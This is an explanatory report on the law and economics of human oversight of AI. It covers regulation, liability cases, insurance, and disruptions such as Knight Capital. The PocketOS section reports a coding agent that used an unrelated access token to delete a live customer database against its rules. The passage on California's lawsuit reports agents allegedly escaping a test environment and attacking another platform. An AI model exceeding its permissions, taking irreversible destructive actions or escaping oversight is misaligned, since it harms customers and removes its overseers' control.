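The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

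### What is in force in Colorado

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, but on 14 May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect, the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The new law has lighter duties and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). As of early December 2026, neither law is in force.

Colorado's SB 26-189 applies where automated tools "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains. This weakens the incentive to add a nominal reviewer, because a firm would still owe the duties of transparency and documentation if the tool's score materially influenced the reviewer's decision. California's rules, by contrast, don't cover a tool if a qualified person analyses its score and then decides. Firms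 in Colorado can still argue about what counts as "material".

The AI company xAI sued over the original act, and a court put enforcement on hold. LawFuel reported in mid-2026 that the hold also covers SB 26-189 and lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI doesn't have to file that request until the state has finalised its rules. If that timetable still stands, firms could have duties from January that Colorado can't yet enforce.

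The Colorado Privacy Act, an older law in force since July 2023, lets people opt out of profiling for important decisions. Its rules distinguish processing with no human review, processing that a human reviews without much engagement, and processing in which a human meaningfully considers the data and can change the outcome. A firm can refuse an opt-out only in the last case, so adding a nominal reviewer does not let it refuse.

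### Firms that leave the work to agents

UK and US regulators are applying existing law to AI agents, which may take hundreds of actions that nobody reviews, instead of waiting for new statutes. On 30 October 2026, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) published a joint statement by its four members, which regulate competition and consumer protection, finance, data protection and communications. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026) covers how existing legal frameworks apply to personal AI agents, which act for individual users. In November, the regulators also wrote to ministers about what they expect of firms that bring such agents to market (DRCF, 2026).

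The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had already addressed businesses that use agents to deal with customers. Its March 2026 research found that greater autonomy "also brings greater responsibility", according to Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026). The law firm also reads a DRCF paper from the same month as warning that human involvement must be real and not a rubber stamp. In guidance accompanying its research, the CMA expects businesses to have people regularly review how agents handle prices, refunds and complaints, and to correct problems quickly, according to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*.

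UK consumer law doesn't penalise weak oversight itself, but the firm breaks the law if, for example, its agent misleads customers about refunds, which oversight can prevent. Since April 2025, the CMA has been able to fine firms up to 10% of worldwide turnover for such breaches. For the firm with a turnover of €2 billion, that is €200 million, more than three times the maximum for a deployer under Article 99.

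Zweifel-Keegan argues in *A view from DC*, an opinion piece from October 2026, that US consumer protection liability also extends to what autonomous agents do. Criminal hacking laws may not apply as broadly. A firm could therefore be liable to consumers for an agent's deception even if nobody at the firm intended it.

### Penalties so far

The Dutch fine of almost €825 million against Uber, now under appeal, covers poor information to drivers as well as missing oversight. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't require a regulator to show that the automated decisions were wrong, so even a system that suspended only fraudulent drivers could break the rule.

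A decision may still count as automated even if staff are involved. In a separate case that drivers brought, Uber argued that employees had reviewed its decisions to deactivate accounts. An Amsterdam appeal court found in 2023 that the employees' involvement appeared to be little more than symbolic, and treated the decisions as automated.

Human involvement was also inadequate at Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain that used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. Employees received alerts and then followed, searched or confronted customers, some of whom the software had misidentified. In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Rite Aid had failed to train these employees properly, tell them that matches could be wrong, or track how often they were. In one five-day period, the system produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores, all for supposed matches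 to a single image.

Rite Aid disputed the allegations but agreed to a settlement that banned it from using facial recognition for security for five years. It paid no fine, but a ban could cost a firm that depends heavily on a system more than a fine would, because the firm would have to do the work some other way. The FTC used its general power over unfair business practices, so it didn't need a law that mentions AI or human oversight.

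These cases show that regulators can act against both missing and perfunctory oversight, but not how likely a typical firm is to be penalised. Uber and Rite Aid are large companies whose systems affected many people, and regulators probably never see most weak reviews.

### What a postponed duty changes today

As of early December 2026, the main rules stand as follows.

| Rule | Status | How oversight matters | Maximum penalty |
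|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | A decision without meaningful human involvement needs a special legal basis | €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| UK consumer law | In force | Oversight helps prevent breaches by a firm's agents | Up to 10% of turnover |
| Colorado Privacy Act | In force | Real human involvement allows a firm to refuse an opt-out | Fines per violation |
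| California's rules on automated decisions | Compliance due 1 January 2027 | Real human involvement takes a tool outside the rules | $2,663 per violation, or $7,988 if intentional (2025 amounts) |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Due 1 January 2027; enforcement may be on hold | A tool can be covered even if a person decides | Depends on state enforcement |
| AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 | The deployer must assign capable overseers | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher for large firms |
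| AI Act, high-risk systems in products | From 2 August 2028 | Same | Same |

Suppose a large European employer signs a three-year contract for a recruitment system, starting on 1 January 2027. Article 26 can't lead to a fine in the first 11 months, but on the current timetable it would apply for the remaining 25. The employer would therefore need trained overseers for most of the contract. It makes sense to ask the provider now for the override functions and information those overseers will need, unless the employer can add these cheaply later.

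The exemption for older systems could change this calculation. If the provider puts the recruitment system on the market before 2 December 2027 and never significantly changes its design, Article 26 may not apply to it. That gives firms a reason to buy early and avoid major updates, even if the updates would make the system safer. Relying on the exemption is also risky, because a provider may replace the underlying AI model during the contract, and the employer may have little control over whether the change counts as significant. Some firms may also bet on another postponement, since the last one came only days before the deadline.

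The effect of the delay depends on how the employer uses the system. If the system rejects candidates by itself, Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, and the employer needs either a valid exception with safeguards or a reviewer who really decides. The AI Act would add relatively little to the cost of that reviewer. But if the system only ranks candidates and a recruiter makes a genuine choice using other evidence, Article 22 may not apply. The delay then removes most of the specific legal pressure to train the recruiter and monitor the rankings, although discrimination law still applies if the rankings are biased.

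## When does an organisation have to pay for its AI system's mistakes?

A regulator's fine goes to the state, but people harmed by an AI system can sue for compensation, mostly under laws that are much older than the AI Act and unaffected by its delay. Oversight helps a deployer in court more with some kinds of claim than with others.

| Kind of claim | What the claimant has to prove | How oversight affects the result |
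|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The firm owed them care, took too little, and caused harm as a result | Directly, because good checks are evidence of care |
| Negligent misrepresentation | They reasonably relied on a false statement that the firm made carelessly | Directly, for the same reason |
| Breach of contract | The firm broke a promise | Usually very little, unless the firm promised the oversight itself |
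| Unintentional discrimination | A practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage | Indirectly, by revealing the problem early or supporting a defence |
| Strict product liability | A defective product caused the harm | Very little, because having taken care is no defence |

The details of liability law vary between countries. A firm's liability exposure is the total it can expect to pay on claims over its AI system's mistakes, with each possible payment weighted by its probability. For example, a 1% chance of a €5 million judgment adds €50,000 to the firm's exposure.

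### Careless mistakes

An AI error doesn't prove negligence by itself, since careful firms make mistakes too. Suppose a hospital's software misses a fracture and the patient sues. The hospital has a better defence if it tested the software, trained the radiologists who check its results, and followed up on earlier misses. If it gave each radiologist three seconds per scan, it would have to explain why that was reasonable. Courts may weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would probably have prevented, a comparison known in American law as the Hand formula. The patient also has to show that the carelessness affected the outcome. If a proper review would have missed the fracture too, the hospital may not have to pay.

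The best-known ruling on a company's chatbot concerns Air Canada's reduced fares for bereaved passengers. In November 2022, on the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about these fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket being issued, but linked to a page that ruled out requests made after the trip. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within a week. Air Canada refused the request, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

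In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for inaccurate information from its chatbot (Rivers, 2024). Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. Customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded C$650.88 in damages. With interest and fees, Air Canada had to pay C$812.02.

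Because the test was reasonable care, evidence of oversight could have helped. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the decision mentions no evidence that anyone had tested it. Comparing the chatbot's answers with the airline's fare rules would probably have exposed the contradiction. A firm would probably get little credit for checks that miss such a basic error. Business Law Today notes that this was not a court decision. It doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but the tribunal's reasoning is ordinary enough that they could easily reach the same result.

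A much larger claim is pending in California. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law, not negligence, but most of its allegations concern inadequate safeguards and monitoring. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

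No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI both built and ran the agents, so the case won't settle how a deployer and a separate provider should share the blame. But California alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its tests. An ordinary deployer that advertises human oversight and doesn't provide it could face a similar claim, even if it had no duty to provide that oversight.

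### Broken promises

A firm that breaks a contract usually has to pay even if it was careful. If a policy covers a broken leg and the insurer's AI system wrongly refuses the claim, the insurer still owes the money, however well it oversaw the system. Oversight can reduce the number of wrong refusals.

A firm that finds a mistake can't always undo it. In 2017, after a technical fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, automated programs completed trades with a customer, B2C2, at about 250 times the market price. Quoine noticed and reversed the trades the next day. In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the reversal broke Quoine's contract with B2C2, which made completed trades irreversible. The programs followed fixed rules, but an AI agent that buys and sells could create the same problem. A price limit or human approval for extreme trades would have helped Quoine more than checking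 trades soon after they were completed.

Oversight matters more when a firm has promised it. UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long patients will need care after they leave hospital. Patients' families allege that the insurer used it in place of doctors' judgement to cut off payment for nursing care. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and bad faith proceed, because the insurer's plan documents stated that clinical staff and doctors make decisions. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

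This ruling and the one on Cigna are among the strongest recent rulings against deployers of AI systems. Both depended on the insurer's own requirements. The judges allowed the claims to go ahead but did not find that either insurer had done anything wrong. Still, a promise of human review in a policy document can give customers grounds to sue if the reviewer only clicks a button.

Some customers get money back without suing. In October 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of an A$440,000 contract with the Australian government after an academic found invented references in its report. Deloitte had used generative AI for part of the work.

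### Discrimination without intent

American employment law prohibits some practices that disadvantage a protected group, even if nobody intended it. Lawyers call this disparate impact. The claimant must show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible, and show that the practice caused the disparity, but doesn't have to show that anyone was careless.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and that every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. In 2023, he sued Workday, the software's provider, rather than the employers that used it.

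In an *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that employers can't escape liability for discrimination by delegating hiring to someone else. She also held that a software provider can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer delegates hiring functions to the provider's software. She reasoned that treating software differently from human decision-makers would let employers hand almost any employment decision to a tool that anti-discrimination law didn't cover.

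In 2025, the same court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim. Workday had argued that its software couldn't reject anyone without some involvement from the employer. Lin answered that the claim was about AI that participates in decisions, which includes more than automatic rejection. An employer therefore can't assume that having a recruiter make the final decision exempts a hiring tool from discrimination law.

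The case expanded in June 2026, when Lin allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly runs its screening tools from its headquarters in the state (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). Under that law, Workday is answerable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. Its software was used to reject about 1.1 billion applications, according to court filings cited in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026), though that figure includes every rejection, lawful or not. Workday denies discrimination and says its technology considers only job qualifications.

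More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider classes, which it says could include millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000. It also says that applicants reported the same outcomes from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

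No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates. If Workday wins in March, each applicant will have to sue alone, and many probably won't because a single claim may cost more than it is worth. That would greatly reduce the amount Workday might have to pay, even if the software is biased.

Employers can also be sued directly. In 2023, the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a lawsuit by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces these laws. The EEOC alleged that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The settlement covered more than 200 applicants, which is about $1,800 each at most. iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing. The alleged rule was simple enough that sorting a month's rejections by age would have revealed it.

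Sellers reports that, according to employment lawyers and the EEOC, employers are responsible for checking for bias in the tools they buy. In Connecticut, a law in force since 1 October 2026 also bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

Oversight can still improve an employer's legal position. An employer may be able to defend a practice that disadvantages one group by showing that the job requires it or, in age cases, that it relies on a reasonable factor other than age. Under California employment rules in force since October 2025, evidence of bias testing is relevant to a claim or defence, including how recent the tests were and how the employer responded to the results. But passing a test may be weak evidence of fairness. Stanford University research cited by Sellers found that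 a hiring tool can pass a bias audit overall while systematically screening out Black applicants.

### Defective products

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer that took every reasonable precaution still has to pay if its defective product causes harm. American courts haven't settled when software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed insofar as they concerned the app's design. Florida's own lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, combines product liability with negligence and unfair trade practices, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). The negligence and trade practices claims could still succeed if the court decides that a chatbot isn't a product. Product liability and negligence also overlap, because many American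 courts call a design defective only if a safer one was reasonably available.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, expressly covers software, including AI. It applies, through national laws, to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules.

Only individuals can claim compensation under the Directive, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, or the loss of data that isn't used for work. Purely financial loss and discrimination don't count. A patient injured by faulty diagnostic software could therefore claim, but a rejected job applicant or a policyholder whose insurance claim was wrongly refused could not.

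The claim is usually against the manufacturer, which for an AI system means the company that developed it. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, as can the importer if the manufacturer is outside the EU. A deployer that only uses a system does not normally face this kind of claim. It becomes a manufacturer if it builds a system for its own use, markets one under its own name, or substantially modifies one and puts it into service. A hospital that retrains a bought system on its own scans would need to check whether the retraining counts as a substantial modification.

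Somebody outside the company can rarely show what went wrong inside an AI system, so the Directive makes proof easier. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. The court must then presume a defect if:

- the defendant fails to disclose that evidence
- the product breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm
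- an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the harm

If the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the harm. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely for the court to presume it. Defendants can rebut all of these presumptions.

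Human review at the hospital does little to protect the manufacturer from liability. If a software defect and a radiologist's failure to notice it both contributed to an injury, the manufacturer still owes the patient full compensation, although it may be able to recover some of this from the hospital. How the manufacturer designs the system for oversight could matter more, because once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, a system that nobody can properly override may breach a mandatory safety rule. That would help a claimant establish the presumption of defect.

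A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people sue deployers for carelessness. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a deployer's failure to monitor a system as instructed had led to the harmful output. The European Commission dropped the proposal from its work programme in February 2025, and no successor has been proposed, as Bauer (2026) notes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*. Someone harmed by a deployer's weak oversight must therefore generally prove fault and causation under national law, without these aids.

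### Records that can help either side

A log of checks protects a firm only if the firm acts on what the checks find. Suppose checkers at the insurer from the earlier examples find in March that its claims system misreads one kind of medical invoice. If the insurer fixes the fault in April and records the fix in its decision log, it has good evidence of care. But if managers take no action until September, a customer harmed in August can use the same log to prove that the insurer knew about the fault.

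This gives a firm a reason not to record warnings it doesn't expect to act on. Keeping no record is usually a mistake, because the customer can still prove the harm from their own documents, and the firm then has no evidence that it took care. In Moffatt's case, Air Canada disputed the size of the claim but supplied no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been. Rivers inferred that such evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure of C$380 per flight. Air Canada also lost its contract argument because it never supplied the relevant terms.

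In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, except for confidential legal advice. That exception became important in Mobley's case in May 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that Workday could withhold its bias tests because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. But it had to hand over official reports on the make-up of its own workforce. Workday uses the same AI tools as its customers, so the reports could show whether it knew about possible disparities.

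Maatman and colleagues advise companies to run bias tests under their lawyers' direction. That may protect a firm in court, but it also makes the tests less useful. The ruling relied partly on Workday's tests being for legal advice and not for business use, so a firm that uses its tests to improve a product could lose the protection. A firm also can't normally rely on test results as proof of care while refusing to show them to the other side. It has to choose between the two, possibly before it knows the results.

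The records may also be held by someone else. The court found that Workday did not control its customers' applicant data and so didn't have to produce it, while some of those customers told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. A deployer that expects to need a provider's logs should secure access to them in the contract.

Under American law, a firm that reasonably expects a lawsuit must stop deleting relevant records, even if it normally deletes them on a schedule. If it loses electronic records because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, a judge can order measures to make up for the loss. If it destroyed them to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to assume they were unfavourable to the firm, or decide the case against it. In May 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, because news publishers suing it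 over copyright wanted them as evidence. The order to keep new logs ended that September.

Firms also need to decide how long to keep logs when nobody is threatening to sue. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but a claimant under the Product Liability Directive has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and who was responsible. California requires employers to keep data from automated employment decisions for four years. But the GDPR prohibits firms from keeping personal data for longer than they need it. One compromise is to keep the records of tests, errors and corrections for years, and to delete most personal details sooner.

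### Who bears the loss in the end

A deployer that has to compensate someone may try to recover the money from the AI system's provider. Their contract may include an indemnity, which is a promise by one company to cover certain losses of the other. Big AI providers commonly offer indemnities for copyright claims, but these don't cover a wrong decision about a customer. Software contracts often cap the provider's total liability at about a year's fees. If a deployer pays €200,000 a year and a fault in the system costs it €3 million, such a cap would leave it with €2.8 million of the loss. The cap doesn't bind the injured person, who can still claim the full amount from whichever company is legally responsible.

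Contracts may also require the deployer to have a person check the output. A deployer that skips the check could lose both its claim against the provider and its best defence against the customer. Even without such a clause, the two companies may blame each other. Bot Mutiny reports that Workday, for example, calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" in dispute and points out that each customer chooses which features to switch on.

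Insurance policies used to cover some of these losses without mentioning AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest exclusion removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. Each insurer decides whether to use the wording, so two deployers with the same chatbot may have very different cover. The exclusions don't automatically apply to other policies, such as those for professional errors, or to AI that isn't generative.

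Some insurers have started to sell separate cover for AI, with conditions. In 2025, the start-up Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays if a system performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. Under a policy like that, a firm whose claims system is wrong 2% of the time would probably still bear the cost of those expected errors, but might be covered if the error rate rose to 6%. Another start-up, AIUC, links insurance for AI agents to an audit against its own standard. With conditions like these, a firm with weak controls may pay more for cover or fail to get any, so oversight matters financially even for claims where it is no defence.

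A firm applying for insurance has to describe its controls honestly. In 2022, the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a cyber policy because the customer had wrongly stated that it used multi-factor authentication, an extra login check. The customer agreed to give up the policy. A deployer that claims to have human review could also risk losing its policy if its reviewers approve the system's outputs without checking them.

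### A pledge as evidence of human back-up

Some providers of AI services promise that people will step in when the AI fails. A customer can see that the provider has assigned staff to this, but not whether they would catch a failure. Bauer analyses one way a provider might signal that its staff would catch failures, a pledge to pay the customer a fixed sum if the work fails. A provider with capable staff can afford a large pledge because the staff prevent most failures, whereas a provider with sham back-up would have to pay too often.

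For the signal to work, the pledge must meet three conditions. Let *v* be the value of the contract, *L* the pledge, and *θ* the probability that the customer can prove a failure when one occurs.

- To compensate the customer fully, *L* must be at least *v/θ*.
- To be credible, *L* must be no more than the provider could actually pay.
- To be enforceable, *L* must be no more than *m* × *v*, where *m* is the multiple of the actual loss that courts will enforce.

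Suppose a contract is worth €100,000 and the customer can prove half of all failures (*θ* = 0.5). The pledge must then be at least €200,000, so *m* must be at least 2. The required pledge grows if the customer checks the work with an AI system built on the same underlying model as the provider's, since both may make the same mistakes. If that reduces *θ* to 0.4, the pledge must be at least €250,000.

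The value of *m* depends on the country. Since 2015, English courts have enforced agreed payments above the actual loss as long as they aren't out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer asks what would happen if courts accepted maintaining human back-up as such an interest. The reasoning is circular, because courts would see an interest worth protecting only if pledges already distinguished real back-up from sham, which they can do only if courts enforce large ones. In the model, *m* = 1 + *λF*(*m*), where *λ* is the most that courts would add to ordinary compensation and *F*(*m*) is the share of cases in which a pledge of *m* times the loss is large enough to work.

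One solution is always *m* = 1, at which courts enforce only compensation and a pledge works only if the customer can prove every failure. A higher solution exists only if *λ* is large enough. Bauer puts the threshold at 1.95, and *λ* is below that in the United States and Austria. For England, the model starts from a multiple of about four. The tipping point there is 1.77 times the loss, and if firms expect courts to enforce more than that, the expectation sustains itself, while a lower expectation falls back to 1.

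Bauer then treats the insurance exclusions of January 2026 as a cut in what providers can afford to pledge. In the simulation, a deep cut pushes *m* below the tipping point within three periods, and thirty periods after insurance returns, *m* is still 1. An exclusion that lasts only one period has no lasting effect. In related work, Bauer adds that customers learn nothing from an insured pledge if the insurer doesn't monitor the provider, which favours cover that depends on controls.

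The model makes strong assumptions, including that providers always draft the largest pledge courts might allow, and that courts either enforce it in full or reduce it to ordinary compensation. Bauer chose the main values to fit legal sources and an earlier paper's range of cases, rather than estimating them from data on contracts or judgments. Bauer knows of no court that has accepted human back-up as a legitimate interest. A computer check of the core of the proof shows that the results follow from the assumptions, but not that courts behave this way.

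Bauer also has a commercial interest, which the paper discloses. Bauer is the founder and managing director of a firm that sells compliance advice, and has written a practitioners' book that draws on this research. This is a reason to seek independent estimates before relying on numbers such as 1.77. A deployer can still use the three basic conditions, which don't depend on those numbers, to judge whether a provider's guarantee is large enough to be meaningful.

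Even if the model correctly predicts the collapse, the damage may be small. Companies can often get around the limits on penalties by putting the incentive elsewhere in the contract, for example by making part of the fee payable only if the work succeeds. Bauer calculates that losing large pledges would cost no more than drafting such substitutes.

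## What if an AI failure stops the organisation's work?

Fines and damages usually come months or years after a failure, but a disruption costs money from the first minute. The organisation can't serve its customers, and it has to deal with whatever the system did before somebody stopped it.

### What makes a disruption expensive

The harm from an AI failure depends mainly on how fast errors spread, how long they go unnoticed, whether anyone can undo them, whether people can do the work by hand in the meantime, and how many other systems depend on the one that failed.

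Suppose a faulty update makes the hypothetical insurer's claims system miscalculate every payment. The system settles 20,000 claims a month, or about 27 an hour if it runs day and night. If somebody notices the fault within an hour, the insurer has about 27 settlements to correct, but if the fault begins on Friday evening and nobody looks until Monday morning, 60 hours later, it has about 1,600. The insurer can easily top up payments that were too small, but some customers may already have spent the ones that were too large.

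Once the insurer switches the system off, settling the claims by hand would take about eleven full-time employees. If the insurer has kept only two trained handlers, they can settle fewer than a fifth of the claims, and the backlog grows by more than 500 claims a day. Software that takes its figures from the claims system, such as a tool that forecasts how much cash the insurer needs, also stops or runs on bad data. The insurer may already know from its materiality ratings that the claims system is important, but it still has to work out which of these problems to prepare for.

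### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its failure involved ordinary software, not AI, but the software acted faster than the people watching it could respond. The fullest record is the US securities regulator's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

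Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The router still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that stopped this function when an order was complete, and didn't retest the function. New code in July 2012 reused the setting that had switched the old function on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, so orders with that setting activated the old function there. Because Knight had moved the counter, the function kept sending smaller orders to exchanges after the customers' orders had been filled.

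The timeline below is based on the SEC's order, except for the trading volumes and the 9:35 call. The trading volumes come from a New York Times analysis reported by Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced. The 9:35 call comes from a news report, quoted on Slashdot, that cited unnamed sources.

| Time in New York | What happened | What could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| From 27 July | The technician misses the eighth server | A second person checking the installation |
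| 8:01 | An internal system starts sending emails about the error, 97 of them before the market opens | Somebody assigned to read them |
| 9:30 | The market opens, and senior staff see a large position building up in one account | An automatic limit that blocks further orders |
| 9:32 | Trading across the New York Stock Exchange is more than double its recent average | A stop switch, and someone with clear authority to use it |
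| About 9:35 | The exchange calls Knight | The same |
| Time unknown | Staff remove the new code from the seven correct servers, which activates the old function there too | Disconnecting from the market before attempting a repair |
| 9:58 | Trading volume peaks at about six times its recent average | The same, though much of the damage is done |
| About 10:15 | Volume is close to normal again | Only a way to reverse the trades |

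Knight had people monitoring its trading live, but their screen didn't show the limits for each account, sent no alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account involved had a limit of $2 million, which wasn't connected to anything that could block an order. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others. Staff looked through eight sets of software before they found the cause, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg News. They could have disconnected the router without knowing the cause, but Knight had no procedure for when to do so.

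Knight's periodic reviews had also missed the danger, because they never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market. It fixed that system without checking whether others could also send mistaken orders. The 97 emails were probably the best chance Knight missed, since they gave it almost an hour and a half to find the fault before the market opened. But nobody had designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

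Knight could do little about the trades once they had gone through. It asked the SEC for relief from the mistaken trades, but the SEC refused, as Lincoln Daily News (2012) reported. The SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, later said there was no good reason to spread the losses from Knight's mistakes across the market, according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*. Exchanges can technically cancel trades, so these were irreversible because of the market's rules.

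Knight lost more than $460 million on the trades, an average of about $10 million for each minute of the failure. Wagner (2012) reported in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* that the company also took a $143 million charge for the damage to its brand and competitive position. Investors rescued Knight with $400 million in return for a majority stake. The following year, the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of the trading loss.

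### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder described what happened in a post (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the company's database, published its own account (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Both had an interest in where the blame fell, but they agree on the main events.

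On Friday 24 April, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in PocketOS's test environment when it came across login details that didn't match. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live customer database. The deletion took nine seconds. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* confirms the date.

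Crane contacted Railway's chief executive publicly within ten minutes. If someone had deleted the volume through Railway's website, PocketOS would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion. But the agent had sent its command through an older programming interface, which deleted data at once. PocketOS's regular backups were in the same volume and seemed to have been deleted too.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy of its data, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the rest from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the missing data. On Sunday, its chief executive contacted Crane, and Railway restored everything within 30 minutes, according to public statements from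 both reported by Good Morning America (2026). Railway had kept separate disaster backups at another site.

The recovery itself therefore took half an hour, and most of the disruption came from not knowing that recovery was possible. If PocketOS had rehearsed a full restoration with Railway, it would have learned either that these backups existed or that it needed its own.

Restricting the agent's permissions could also have prevented the deletion. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete data. Crane says Railway offered no way to restrict what a token could do. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that Railway's process didn't make it obvious which to choose. Most of the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes are restricted in where they work, not in which actions they allow. A narrower token for PocketOS's live service might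 therefore still have been able to delete the live database.

Crane also wants destructive commands to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a code sent to a person's phone. PocketOS had relied on written rules telling the agent not to run such commands unless a user asked for them, but nothing enforced the rules, and the agent ran a destructive command anyway. When asked why, it listed the rules it had broken, but a model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour.

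Live monitoring could hardly have helped, because nobody can read, understand and stop a command in nine seconds. Checking afterwards failed because, although Crane noticed the deletion quickly, it was already too late to cancel it. Railway has since extended its 48-hour delay to deletions made through its programming interface. That delay would have left Crane almost two days to cancel.

### When checking afterwards is enough

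The time left to undo an error determines how often an organisation has to check for it. The insurer can correct an underpaid claim months later, so it can safely check a sample of small settlements each week. A payment to a fraudulent supplier may be recoverable for only a few hours, so a weekly check would usually come too late to recover the money.

For actions that nobody can undo, the protection has to come earlier:

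- **Limited permissions** stop a system from taking the action at all. They work at any speed, but somebody has to know what each permission allows.
- **Approval of specific actions** suits those that are rare and serious. An agent may run thousands of commands a week and need to delete a database twice a year, so a careful review of each deletion costs very little.
- **Tested backups** can restore data, but they can't bring back money or cancel a trade.
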